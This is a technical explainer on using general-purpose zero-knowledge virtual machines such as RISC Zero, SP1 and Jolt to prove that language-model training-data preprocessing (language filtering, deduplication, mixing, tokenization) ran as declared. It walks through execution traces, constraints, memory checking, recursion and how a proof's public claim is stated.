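# Proving That Training-Data Preprocessing Code Ran as Declared, Using General-Purpose zkVMs

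## What preprocessing code does and what a proof could show about it

Training-data preprocessing turns raw text, most of it copied from the web, into the sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of words) on which a language model trains. Programs do nearly all of this work. They discard documents in the wrong language, remove duplicates, set the proportion of each kind of text, and split the text into tokens. Outsiders usually have only the developer's word for which programs ran.

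A developer might publish its preprocessing code and say that it filtered, deduplicated, mixed and tokenized its corpus with exactly that code. A regulator could check this by obtaining the corpus and running the code again, but the developer may well refuse to share the corpus because it is a trade secret or contains text that the developer has no right to pass on. With a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), the developer could instead run an ordinary compiled program, produce a short proof that it gave a stated output, and hand over the proof without the corpus. However, proving an instruction this way takes far more computation than running it, and far more than proving the same step in a proof system built for that one computation. The main question about using zkVMs for preprocessing is when the ability to prove ordinary code justifies the extra computation.

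Claims about preprocessing can matter for safety. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering pretraining data to keep hazardous biology out of openly released models. Its stronger filter used a blocklist that removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A developer could publish a description of the same filter but run it with only half the blocklist.

### One document through four stages

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes a recent pipeline in unusual detail. Its web data began as 252.6 billion documents from 104 dumps of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The final training mix, Dolma 3 Mix, holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents, and about three quarters of those tokens come from the web. One page in that archive might be an English guide to repairing bicycles, which the crawler collected in 2019 and again in 2023 with a new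 footer.

**Language identification** takes a page's text and returns a language and a score. The Olmo pipeline uses a small ready-made classifier from the fastText library and keeps a document if its score for English is at least 0.65. The bicycle guide passes easily. This filter removed 6.2 billion documents, compared with 103.4 billion removed by simple length limits. After all the filters, 38.7 billion documents remained.

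**Deduplication** compares the page with the rest of the corpus and keeps, drops or shortens it. A first pass computes a 128-bit fingerprint of each text and keeps one document per fingerprint. Our two copies have different footers, so both remain. A second pass uses MinHash, which finds near-duplicates by comparing short signatures made from hashes of word sequences. It looks for pairs with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the distinct sequences found in either document appear in both. The pipeline then checks these candidates with a more exact comparison and keeps the most recently crawled version, so it drops the 2019 copy. A third pass looks for strings of 500 bytes or more that recur in the corpus, and it would probably cut a long cookie notice from the remaining page. These passes left 9.7 billion documents.

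**Data mixing** determines how often the page enters the training set, if at all. Classifiers give each web document one of 24 topics and a quality score. Within a topic, the pipeline discards the lowest 40% by quality and may repeat the best documents up to seven times. Across sources, mixing reduces web text from 8.14 to 4.51 trillion tokens and increases code, by repetition, from 137 to 409 billion. The Olmo team chose the proportions by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best. Proving that a program applied these proportions is a much smaller job than proving how they were found, which would require proving a great deal of model training.

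**Tokenization** turns the text into a list of integers. Most tokenizers use some form of byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces according to a ranked table. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on how tokenizers can leak private prompts, uses the example of the word "BPE" with a mark in front for the preceding space. The tokenizer joins the mark to "B" (rank 426 in the table), then "P" to "E" (rank 1687), and stops with two tokens because there are no more pairs to join.

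The order varies between pipelines. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an earlier model in the same line, puts tokenization last, after mixing. A pipeline may also tokenize earlier for other purposes. Olmo 3's MinHash pass, for example, tokenizes every document before comparing it.

For planning a proof, the stages fall into two pairs by what their results depend on. The result of language identification or tokenization depends on one document and a fixed file, such as a classifier or a merge table. Whether deduplication keeps a document, and how often that document then appears in the training data, depends on billions of other documents.

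Even a careful description can leave some preprocessing details unclear. *Olmo 3* says in its main text that the third deduplication pass split the corpus into 57 parts, but its appendix gives the number as 56. Even this small difference can change the output, because the program only finds repeats within a part. The code that ran would show which number is correct. The released data is not enough to fully resolve the question, because the published mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled.

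When a corpus is public, though, a proof has little advantage over rerunning the code. The Olmo team spent about $11,300 on computing for its whole filtering step. A proof becomes useful when an outsider cannot access the data or cannot afford to rerun the code.

### The cryptographic vocabulary

A proof here is data that one party (the prover) makes and another (the verifier) checks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) lists three properties that a zero-knowledge proof needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, although in practical systems a prover with feasible computing power still has a negligible chance of doing so. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth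 of the statement. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a citizen who qualifies for a benefit by proving that their income is below $30,000, without revealing the income. A proof that is sound but not zero-knowledge is enough when the data are public, but a developer with a secret corpus needs both properties.

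The verifier also needs a way to refer to a corpus it cannot see. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. A commitment uses such a function to fix data in advance. It should be binding, so that the developer cannot later substitute other data, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data. A bare hash is binding but not always hiding, since anyone who guesses a document can hash the guess and compare. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this.

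The usual commitment to a corpus is the root of a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. Changing a comma in any document changes the root. To show that a given document belongs to the corpus, the developer supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path to the root. For 9.7 billion documents that takes 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte at 32 bytes each. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) commits to a training set in this way, and each leaf of its tree also covers the example's source, licence and a digest of its preprocessing.

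Proof systems do not work on programs directly. Many of them need the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications on numbers in a finite field (in the simplest case, whole numbers modulo a large prime). Scaramuzza and colleagues write the statement as

C(x, w) = y

where C is the circuit, x the public input, w the secret input, or witness, and y the public output. In the income example x is the threshold, w the income and y the answer "true". For preprocessing, x could be the commitment to the raw corpus, w the corpus itself, and y the commitment to the processed corpus.

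A circuit has a fixed shape, which makes ordinary programming constructs awkward to express. For "if b then u, else v", a circuit typically computes both u and v and then forms b·u + (1 − b)·v. Another equation, b·(1 − b) = 0, forces b to be 0 or 1. The circuit for a program with thousands of nested choices therefore computes many branches that the program never takes.

With a zkVM, developers don't have to write a new circuit for every program. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) explains that a zkVM encodes the instruction set of a virtual machine as a circuit. RISC Zero and SP1, the two zkVMs that matter most here, use RISC-V, an open processor standard to which Rust, C and C++ compile. The developer writes a program in Rust and compiles it for RISC-V. The zkVM then executes the program, records the run and proves that the record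 is consistent. Sigma Prime's security guide to SP1 describes the same sequence, with a last step that compresses the proof.

The program whose run the zkVM proves is called the guest. The host is the machine that gives the guest its inputs and makes the proof, and the verifier does not have to trust the host. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) gives a small example of this division from blockchain identity. The guest takes a secret key, checks that it matches a public key, and outputs the public key with a commitment to a value derived from the secret key. The secret key stays on the host, and everyone else sees only the proof and the public outputs. In preprocessing, the corpus takes the place of the secret key. It is hidden from the verifier but not from whoever runs the host, which matters if the developer rents its proving capacity.

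### Why ordinary code suits this job

Preprocessing code is long, full of branches and seldom finished, which favours a zkVM because it proves compiled code. The Olmo web pipeline applies filters on addresses, length, symbols, repetition, boilerplate lines, language and suspect sentences before deduplication even starts. *OTRO* calls the tokenizer "branch-heavy and table-driven", in contrast to the matrix multiplications inside a model, for which researchers have built efficient special circuits. *zk-X509* (2026) uses SP1 to parse a legacy certificate format, which is some evidence that a zkVM can handle fiddly code of this kind. A zkVM also makes the code easier to maintain. The Olmo team says that "real preprocessing workflows evolve continuously", and it was still finishing its web data while the first rounds of mixing ran. Each changed filter would require new constraints and a new review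 in a hand-written circuit, whereas a zkVM requires recompiling the guest and publishing a new program identifier, the value that tells a verifier which program ran. The effort of writing circuits does seem to put people off. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a system for valuing training data, leaves zero-knowledge proofs to future work and notes that a circuit for the valuation would add complexity. The argument for a zkVM is weaker where preprocessing itself runs a large neural network. The Olmo team used a language model with 12 billion parameters to look for personal information in its academic PDFs, and a general-purpose zkVM is poorly suited to running such a model.

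### The missing step in verifiable AI pipelines

Balan and colleagues divide an AI pipeline into six steps and ask which of them have cryptographic proofs. The steps are verifying the raw dataset, extracting and analysing data from it, training, evaluation, inference, and unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model). Preprocessing belongs to the second step, where they find that current pipelines "fail to provide full verifiability". In their view, the gap has two parts: selecting a smaller training set from a large raw collection, and transforming the selected data into the form that training needs.

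Proofs for neighbouring steps are further along, at least for small models. Among the systems that Balan and colleagues review, zkDL proves a training update for a network of 10 million parameters in under a second, and ZKAudit proves training on a committed dataset and lets an auditor request checks on the hidden data. A copyright audit with ZKAudit costs $108. These systems are still early, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a more recent survey, describes work on proofs of training as only beginning to formalize and prototype the idea. Balan and colleagues also cite several systems that prove cropping or resizing of a signed photograph.

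For data preparation, they name two exceptions. The ezDPS system proves two signal-processing steps, the discrete wavelet transform and principal component analysis. Another project proves basic table operations such as filtering, sorting and joining. Filtering and sorting are part of a text pipeline, but neither project proves that such a pipeline ran.

Other reviews show the same imbalance. Scaramuzza and colleagues counted twelve studies on proofs of inference, four on training and two on data and preprocessing (ezDPS and ZKAudit). *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts work published up to August 2025 into training, testing and inference, and has no category for preprocessing.

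As of December 2026, there appears to be no published system that cryptographically proves language identification, deduplication, tokenization or mixing over a text corpus, with a zkVM or otherwise. Several projects come close. *ZKPROV* (2025) addresses which dataset a language model was trained on, but not how that dataset was prepared. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves a valuation of training data with a purpose-built protocol. *PAC to the Future* (2026) uses a general-purpose zkVM, RISC Zero, for data processing, but only for privacy-protecting statistical computations, and one of its benchmarks uses samples of 50 data points.

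The fine-tuning system of Akgül and colleagues is probably the closest in purpose. It proves each training step and ties the result to a manifest that lists data sources, filters and digests of the preprocessing code. A digest identifies the code the trainer names but does not show that this code produced the data. A trainer could therefore list the digest of a strict filter and train on unfiltered text, and every proof would still verify.

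Balan and colleagues sketch how to connect a missing step to the others. They advise against a single proof for the whole pipeline, partly because a proof system that is efficient for one stage may be inefficient for the next. Instead, each stage should take the previous stage's outputs and commitments, check them, do its work, commit to the new outputs, and prove that it did all this honestly. A zkVM guest can follow these steps directly. It would read documents, check them against the root of the raw corpus, run the filter, and output the root of the remaining documents. A training proof in a different proof system could then start from that second root, provided that both systems can compute the same hash efficiently enough.

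## How a zkVM turns compiled code into a proof

A zkVM uses nearly all of its computation to prove that the record of a run follows the processor's rules, rather than to run the program. The Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) outlines a pattern in which many RISC-V systems cut the record into segments, prove each segment separately, and combine the proofs into one. A loop that counts the spaces in five bytes of text illustrates how this works.

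### From source code to execution trace

Suppose the bicycle guide begins with "I fix". Those five bytes are 73, 32, 102, 105 and 120, where 32 is the code for a space. In Rust, the loop could look like this:

```rust
let mut count = 0;
for byte in text {
    if *byte == 32 { count += 1; }
}
```

The compiler translates the loop into instructions for a RISC-V processor, which keeps its working values in 32 registers named x0 to x31. An optimizing compiler may rearrange the loop, but a direct translation needs five instructions. Here x10 holds the address of the current byte, x11 the address just past the last byte, x12 the count, x13 the current byte and x14 the number 32.

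| Address | Instruction | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | lbu x13, 0(x10) | Load the current byte into x13 |
| 104 | bne x13, x14, 112 | If the byte is not a space, go to 112 |
| 108 | addi x12, x12, 1 | Add 1 to the count |
| 112 | addi x10, x10, 1 | Move to the next byte |
| 116 | bne x10, x11, 100 | If any bytes remain, go back to 100 |

The proof covers this compiled binary, not the Rust source. If the developer secretly changed the loop to count commas, the binary would change, and so would the program identifier.

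The host then runs the binary in an emulator. This step involves no cryptography and costs little compared with what follows. The emulator produces the execution trace, a table with one row per cycle. With the text at addresses 500 to 504, the first eight rows look like this (PC is the program counter, the address of the current instruction):

| Cycle | PC | Values read | Value written | Next PC |
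| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | x10 = 500, byte at 500 = 73 | x13 = 73 | 104 |
| 2 | 104 | x13 = 73, x14 = 32 | none | 112 |
| 3 | 112 | x10 = 500 | x10 = 501 | 116 |
| 4 | 116 | x10 = 501, x11 = 505 | none | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | x10 = 501, byte at 501 = 32 | x13 = 32 | 104 |
| 6 | 104 | x13 = 32, x14 = 32 | none | 108 |
| 7 | 108 | x12 = 0 | x12 = 1 | 112 |
| 8 | 112 | x10 = 501 | x10 = 502 | 116 |

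Each of the four letters takes four cycles. The space takes five, because the processor also runs the addition at address 108. The loop therefore takes 21 cycles.

### Constraints for an addition and a branch

The host could have put anything in the trace, so each row must satisfy constraints, which are equations that hold only if the instruction did what the RISC-V standard requires.

Cycle 7 adds 1 to the count. SP1 does its arithmetic modulo a prime a little below 2³¹, so a 64-bit number does not fit into one cell of the trace. SP1 splits the number into four 16-bit pieces, called limbs, and adds them the way people add columns of digits on paper. If a and b are the inputs, v the result and c the carries, the constraint for each limb i from 0 to 3 is

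aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = vᵢ + 2¹⁶ · cᵢ₊₁

The first carry is 0, and every later carry must be 0 or 1. In cycle 7, the lowest limb gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so the carry is 0. For 65,535 + 1, the lowest limb of the result would be 0 and the carry would be 1. SP1 discards the carry from the top limb, as a 64-bit processor does.

A dishonest host could still cheat while satisfying these equations. In cycle 7, for example, it could set the lowest limb of the result to 1 − 65,536 and the carry out of that limb to 1. The register would then contain a malformed number, which might make a later comparison give the wrong answer. To prevent this, SP1 adds a range check, which proves that every limb of the result lies between 0 and 65,535.

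A range check is awkward to write as an equation, so zkVMs usually prove it with a lookup argument, which shows that every value in one list also appears in a fixed table. SP1 uses a kind called LogUp. If the trace contains values vᵢ, the table contains entries tⱼ, and mⱼ is the number of times the trace uses tⱼ, then

Σᵢ 1/(X − vᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ)

should hold for every X. A value missing from the table makes the two sides different functions, and testing them at a random X will almost certainly reveal the difference.

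The branch in cycle 2 needs a way to express "not equal". Let a and b be the two bytes, and let d be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The prover also supplies a helper value w. A textbook way to force d to be correct uses two equations:

(a − b) · (1 − d) = 0

(a − b) · w = d

If the bytes differ, the first equation forces d to be 1, and the prover can satisfy the second by setting w to 1/(a − b). If they match, the second equation forces d to be 0. A third constraint sets the next instruction:

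next PC = PC + 4 + d · (offset − 4)

The offset here is 8, the distance from address 104 to 112. In cycle 2 the bytes are 73 and 32, so d is 1 and the next PC is 112. In cycle 6 both bytes are 32, so d is 0 and the processor continues to 108. The same kind of constraint would stop a developer from keeping a page that scored below the threshold for English, because the comparison determines which branch the program takes.

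### How the proof ties each read to an earlier write

In cycle 5, the program loads 32 from address 501. The constraints on that row cannot show that the address contained 32, because the program may have written it millions of cycles earlier. *Global Memory Argument*, part of the documentation from SP1's maker, Succinct, uses a method that Manuel Blum and colleagues devised for checking memory.

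The method keeps two collections of records, a write set and a read set. Each record has an address, a value and the time of the last access. For address 501, it works as follows:

1. When the byte first enters memory, the prover adds (501, 32, time 0) to the write set.
2. In cycle 5, the prover adds the old record (501, 32, time 0) to the read set and a new record (501, 32, time 5) to the write set.
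3. At the end of the run, the prover adds the last record (501, 32, time 5) to the read set.

The two sets now contain the same records. If the host had instead claimed that the byte was 33 in cycle 5, the read set would contain (501, 33, time 0), which is not in the write set. The proof must also show that the old time is earlier than the new one. Otherwise a program could read a value before writing it. A store works like a load, except that the new record has a new value.

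SP1 uses a multiset hash to compare the sets without listing them. *SP1 V4 Turbo* (Roh and Rothblum, 2024) describes how the hash turns each record into a point on an elliptic curve and adds the points. The order of addition does not matter, so two sets with the same records have the same sum. A cheating host would need to find two different sets with the same sum, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The prover can update the sum while the program runs, whereas other methods need random challenges from the verifier, which usually means waiting for the run to finish.

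This check shows that memory was consistent, but not where the first value came from. The host supplied the bytes of "I fix". To show that they belong to a particular corpus, the guest has to hash them and check the result against a commitment.

### Checking millions of rows at once

The verifier cannot read the trace because it is far too long and contains the documents. The prover therefore turns the trace into a polynomial and commits to it. A polynomial commitment is a short value that binds the prover to one polynomial and lets the prover later show that the polynomial equals y at a point x.

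A column of eight entries, for example, can become a polynomial in three variables. Setting each variable to 0 or 1 gives one of the eight entries, and other inputs give values in between. SP1 uses these polynomials, which are called multilinear because no variable is raised to a power above one. Succinct's *Shard Proofs* explains that SP1 has a separate table for each kind of instruction, such as addition or multiplication, but joins all the columns into one polynomial. Earlier versions committed to each column separately, so combining proofs later took more computation.

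Once the prover has committed to the trace, the check proceeds in three steps.

**Combine the constraints.** Each constraint can be written as an expression that should equal 0 in every row. For example, the rule that a carry c is 0 or 1 becomes c · (1 − c) = 0. If the host wrote a carry of 2, that row would give −2. The verifier multiplies each row's result by an unpredictable weight and requires the total to be 0. Even one nonzero result makes the total nonzero, except with negligible probability.

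The sum-check protocol takes n rounds to reduce a claim about a sum over 2ⁿ rows to a claim about one random point. In each round, the prover sends a small polynomial and the verifier replaces one variable with a random number. A table of about four million rows takes 22 rounds. The verifier then needs the value of each column only at that point.

**Open the commitment.** The prover shows that the committed polynomial really gives those values.

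In practice, the prover gets the random numbers by hashing the commitment and its own earlier messages, instead of exchanging messages with the verifier. It therefore cannot change the trace once it knows where the verifier will test it. An SP1 proof contains the commitment, the lookup proof, the combined constraint check, the values at the random point and a proof of those values.

RISC Zero uses an older method for the same purpose. According to L2BEAT, a site that reviews blockchain systems, RISC Zero uses a STARK (a type of proof based on hash functions) with a test called FRI. It represents each column as a polynomial in a single variable, and FRI checks that the committed values come from a polynomial of low degree.

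### Segments and recursion

Proving a long trace in one piece would take too much memory, so the host cuts it into segments, which SP1 calls shards. The Ethereum Foundation considers runs of up to a billion instructions. L2BEAT puts the size of an SP1 shard at about 2²² (4.2 million) cycles, so a billion cycles would need roughly 240 shards. The space-counting loop could process just under 250 million bytes in a billion cycles.

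If the host cuts the example after cycle 4, the second segment must start at address 100, where the first one stopped, and the load in cycle 5 must read 501 from x10. In SP1, each segment (called a shard) publishes its starting program counter and the one it expects next, and a later check compares these values between neighbouring shards. The read and write sets for stored values cover the whole run, so a read in one shard can match a write in another. RISC Zero instead includes in each segment's proof a Merkle root of the machine's memory at the start and another at the end, and the end root of one segment must match the start root of the next.

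Many machines can prove the segments at the same time, but the result is hundreds of proofs. Recursion reduces them to one. Checking a proof is itself a computation, mostly hashing and field arithmetic, so a prover can prove that it checked several proofs and accepted them all. Succinct's *Recursion* describes the steps in SP1:

1. Shards contain different mixes of instruction tables, so a first round converts every proof to the same shape.
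2. The next round combines the proofs in groups, typically of three or four, and further rounds combine the results. With groups of four, 240 proofs become 60, then 15, then 4, then 1.
3. If the proof has to be very short, SP1 proves it once more in Groth16, a system based on elliptic curves. Blockchains need this because they charge for every byte.

If proof size were the only concern, a regulator checking a few proofs on an ordinary computer could stop after the second step. But in SP1, the third step is currently also the step that provides zero knowledge.

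### How precompiles attach to the processor

Some operations take a lot of computation to prove one instruction at a time. The hash function SHA-256, for example, processes each block of data in 64 rounds of additions and bit rotations, which takes thousands of ordinary instructions. A precompile replaces those instructions with a single call.

The guest puts the input in memory and makes a system call with the input's address. The processor's trace contains the call but none of the hash function's rounds. A separate table, with constraints written only for that function, contains the computation. A lookup argument matches each call with an entry in that table. The precompile's reads and writes go into the same read and write sets as any other memory access, so later instructions can use the result.

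The separate table makes precompiles easier to add. SP1's project page credits the idea of precompiles to Cairo, an earlier zkVM whose "builtins" were part of the processor, which limited how complex they could be. According to Succinct, a precompile takes less work to prove than ordinary instructions because it avoids moving data in and out of registers at each small step and because its table has no columns for unrelated instructions.

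Existing precompiles mostly serve blockchains, so they cover hash functions, digital signatures and arithmetic on very large numbers. In preprocessing, they would help with hashing documents and building Merkle trees, but not with the loop that counts spaces. RISC Zero has let developers add their own precompiles since version 1.2, so a developer could write one for other steps. That would require writing and reviewing a circuit, which is the work a zkVM is supposed to avoid.

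### Why one instruction costs so much

The useful work in cycle 7 is adding 1 to 0. The proof has to establish a good deal more:

- The instruction at address 108 of the committed program really is "add 1 to x12".
- Register x12 contained 0, according to the latest earlier write.
- The old record of x12 is earlier than the current cycle, which takes a range check.
- The four limb equations hold, each carry is 0 or 1, and each limb of the result is in range.
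- Register x12 now contains 1, with a new time.
- The next instruction is at address 112.

Even decoding the instruction takes several constraints. Nexus' *Proving*, the documentation of another zkVM, gives an example of this type, "addi x12, x12, 1", which the binary stores as the four bytes 19, 6, 22 and 0. The third byte combines four bits of the source register's number (6) with four bits of the constant (1), so a constraint checks that 6 + 16 · 1 = 22. The other three bytes need similar checks. Jolt avoids repeating this work by decoding the program once in advance, so each cycle only has to prove a lookup into the decoded program.

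Jolt's memory works in units of eight bytes, and a16z crypto's *R1CS constraints* shows that smaller loads, such as a single byte, expand into a sequence of internal instructions. This matters for text, which programs often read one byte at a time. As a rough indication of how much expansion can add, a16z crypto's *Jolt Alpha* lists an example of a multiplication followed by a division, with 9 RISC-V cycles but 16 internal ones.

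A larger instruction set can also increase the prover's work. In *MUXProofs*, Di, Xia and colleagues note that a standard design makes the prover handle the constraints of the entire instruction set at each step, although only one instruction runs. SP1 largely avoids this by using separate tables, but it needs extra lookups to connect them.

A custom circuit for the same job shows how much of this comes from the processor. For each byte b, let s be 1 if the byte is a space and 0 otherwise, again with a helper value w:

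(b − 32) · s = 0

(b − 32) · w = 1 − s

The count is the sum of the five values of s. The circuit needs ten small equations and one sum, while the zkVM needs 21 cycles, each with most of the checks above. The circuit has no program counter, registers or instructions to decode. However, it only counts spaces in five bytes, and a longer text needs a larger circuit or padding. The zkVM can run the same binary on text of any length.

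Proving that a program ran correctly takes roughly 10,000 times as much computation as running it, down from millions of times four years earlier, according to a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*. The 10,000 figure is for the newest version of Jolt and comes from the team that builds it.

### How the main zkVMs differ

RISC Zero, SP1 and Jolt all run ordinary RISC-V programs, but they differ in ways that matter for a secret text corpus.

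| zkVM | Word size | Proof system | Precompiles | Zero knowledge by default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RISC Zero | 32 bits | Hash-based STARK with FRI; optional Groth16 | Built in; applications can add their own | Yes |
| SP1 (Hypercube) | 64 bits | Hash-based, with multilinear polynomials and sum-check; optional Groth16 | Built in, as extra tables | No; the Groth16 step adds it |
| Jolt | 64 bits | Lookups and sum-check, with elliptic-curve or lattice commitments | No separate precompiles; custom instructions for some cryptography | No; optional in the elliptic-curve version |

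**Word size** affects speed and memory. Deduplication code often works with 64-bit hashes. Adding two 64-bit numbers takes one instruction on SP1 or Jolt but about four on RISC Zero, which has to add the halves separately and handle the carry. A 32-bit program also cannot address more than 4 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the document-signature table that a single run can hold. SP1 had the same limits until its current version, which Succinct's *Introduction* describes as having a 64-bit instruction set.

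**Jolt** replaces most instruction constraints with lookups. To compare 73 with 32, it looks up the pair in a table that lists the answer for every possible pair. For two 64-bit inputs, that table would have 2¹²⁸ entries, far too many to build, but the tables in *Jolt* (Arun, Setty and Thaler, 2023) have enough structure that nobody has to write them out. For addition, Jolt adds the numbers directly, because its field is large enough to hold a 64-bit sum, and uses a lookup only to remove the overflow.

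The Jolt team objects to precompiles on principle. In *The key ingredient for builders* (2026), a16z crypto argues that precompiles need experts to design them and are more likely to contain bugs. If Jolt can stay fast without them, it would suit preprocessing well, since little of that work matches existing precompiles. However, Jolt still treats some cryptographic operations as special cases, with custom instructions listed in its documentation.

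The range of commitment schemes available for Jolt has grown quickly. The lattice version, which is meant to resist quantum computers, came out in September 2026. LayerZero, a blockchain company that builds on Jolt, announced a hash-based version of its Jolt Pro prover on November 29 (Chowdhary, 2026, *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro*).

**OpenVM** is designed to be modular. It treats even the basic RISC-V instructions as an extension, so a developer can add new instructions with their own tables without changing a central processor. Such an extension could compute MinHash signatures. Version 2.0 has a new hash-based proof system called SWIRL, which also uses sum-check and LogUp. zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026) covers its main parts, including a recursive verifier that zkSecurity describes as 39 connected sets of constraints.

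**Magnetar** is the newest of the five. Srinath Setty, who co-invented Jolt's proof method, introduced it for Microsoft Research in *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar* (2026). Microsoft presents it as a faster system that supports standard programming languages and resists quantum attacks. It has only been public since October, so a developer choosing a zkVM today would have little outside experience to rely on.

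Some zkVMs do not provide **zero knowledge**, despite the name, and a developer needs it to keep a corpus secret. According to Jolt's documentation, someone may be able to extract the inputs from a proof made without its zero-knowledge option. The option does not yet work with Jolt's lattice version, so such a developer has to use the slower elliptic-curve version.

SP1's hash-based proofs are not zero-knowledge either. A developer can keep them on its own machines and release only the final Groth16 proof, which is zero-knowledge. Succinct is developing a replacement. *VEIL*, by Dalal and Hemo, describes a way to add zero knowledge to proofs like SP1's without elliptic curves. Wrapping a whole proof in a second, zero-knowledge proof takes a lot of computation because the second proof has to prove a lot of hashing. VEIL instead hides the hashed data by mixing in random values, and wraps only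 the small algebraic part of the proof. In a prototype, this increased the prover's work by about 3%, the verifier's work by 22% and the proof's size by 12%.

VEIL's security argument runs to about 30 pages. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal reports using an AI model to write the main theorems and their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This exposed one error, which was that a protocol Succinct had called perfectly zero-knowledge could leak a negligible amount of information. Succinct has not yet built VEIL into SP1, so a developer who wants to keep a corpus secret with SP1 still needs the Groth16 step. RISC Zero's proofs are zero-knowledge without that step.

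## Stating the claim: commitments to the corpus, the program and the result

A regulator can only use a zkVM proof if its public outputs identify the corpus, the settings and the result. For one preprocessing stage, the claim could read:

> Program P, run on the data committed as R_in with parameters C, gives data committed as R_out and counts N.

More exactly, the developer proves that it knows documents D, settings θ, a random value ρ and processed documents D′ that satisfy four equations:

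root(D) = R_in

hash(θ, ρ) = C

P(D, θ) = (D′, N)

root(D′) = R_out

The documents, the settings and the random value stay private. The verifier sees the other five values.

| Public value | What it fixes | How the verifier uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | The compiled program | Rebuilds the program from source and compares |
| R_in | The documents that went in, and their order | Compares it with a root published earlier |
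| C | Thresholds, blocklists and other settings | Checks that every run used the same ones |
| R_out | The documents that came out | Looks for it as the input of the next stage |
| N | How many documents the program read and kept | Judges whether the result is plausible |

The guest has to filter the same copy of each document that it hashes. If it read the text from the host twice, once to hash and once to filter, a dishonest host could supply different text the second time.

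A developer may want to hide its thresholds because they could help others copy or evade the filter. Hiding them requires the random value ρ, since an outsider could otherwise find a two-decimal threshold between 0 and 1 by trying about a hundred values.

However, hiding the settings weakens the claim, because even an empty blocklist has a valid commitment. The guest can partly compensate by checking that the secret settings meet a public condition, such as an English threshold of at least 0.65 or a blocklist containing every term on a regulator's list.

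The counts give the regulator an easy check on the whole claim. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* removed 8.42% of documents, so a developer who reports running the same filter on similar text but removing only 0.1% would need to explain the difference. More detailed counts, such as the number of documents per topic, would give the regulator more information but also reveal the data mix.

### Program identifiers and reproducible builds

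RISC Zero calls its program identifier the image ID. According to RISC Zero's *FAQ*, the zkVM computes it by loading the binary into memory and taking a Merkle root of that initial memory. Debugging information and timestamps do not affect the image ID because the zkVM never loads them. In SP1, compiling a program gives a large proving key for the prover and a small verification key that serves as the identifier.

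The identifier also covers any file the developer compiles into the program, such as the fastText language classifier. If the host supplies the classifier instead, the guest must hash it and include the hash in C. Otherwise the developer could swap in a classifier that labels every page as English.

An identifier is a string of random-looking digits. A developer could publish the source code of a strict filter next to the identifier of a lenient one, and every proof would still verify. The verifier must therefore compile the published source and derive the identifier from the compiled program.

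This only works if the same source always gives the same binary. It often doesn't, because the output can depend on compiler versions, library versions and even folder names. Succinct's *Compiling Programs* warns that SP1's ordinary build command may not be reproducible. SP1 can also run the compiler inside a Docker container, a packaged environment with fixed software, which gives an identical binary on every platform. RISC Zero has a similar tool.

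Succinct's *Reproducible Builds* shows how this works for SP1 Helios, a blockchain project. The reader builds the program in a named version of the container, derives the verification key, and compares it with the key in the project's blockchain contract. The reader must still trust the compiler in the container, but not the project's own copy of the binary.

A developer who considers the filter a trade secret could let a regulator rebuild it in confidence, but everyone else would then have to trust the regulator. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes a method for proving training runs that offers another option. A public checking program reads a private description of the model and training procedure, and outsiders see only a hash of that description. A preprocessing version would have a public filtering engine and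 a secret file of rules. As with the secret blocklist, though, the rules might do nothing.

### What a receipt contains

RISC Zero packages a proof as a receipt, whose two main parts are a journal and a seal. The journal contains the outputs that the guest program makes public, here R_in, C, R_out and N. The seal is the cryptographic proof. According to RISC Zero's *Key Terminology*, the seal covers a "receipt claim", which includes the journal, the image ID and whether the program ended normally.

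The verifier supplies the image ID it expects, checks the receipt against it, and reads the journal. RISC Zero's *Receipts 101* says the verifier should build this image ID or get it from a trusted channel. A verifier that accepts the image ID that arrives with the receipt learns only that some program wrote the values in the journal.

Receipts differ in size and in how much they reveal about the run. A composite receipt has a separate proof for each segment of the run, a succinct receipt combines them into one, and a Groth16 receipt is smaller still. Proofs that have not gone through recursion leak the length of the run, which would give a rough idea of how much text the developer processed. According to RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model*, recursion removes this leak. The company designs its proofs to hide all inputs but has not proved mathematically that they do, and it urges caution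 where privacy is critical.

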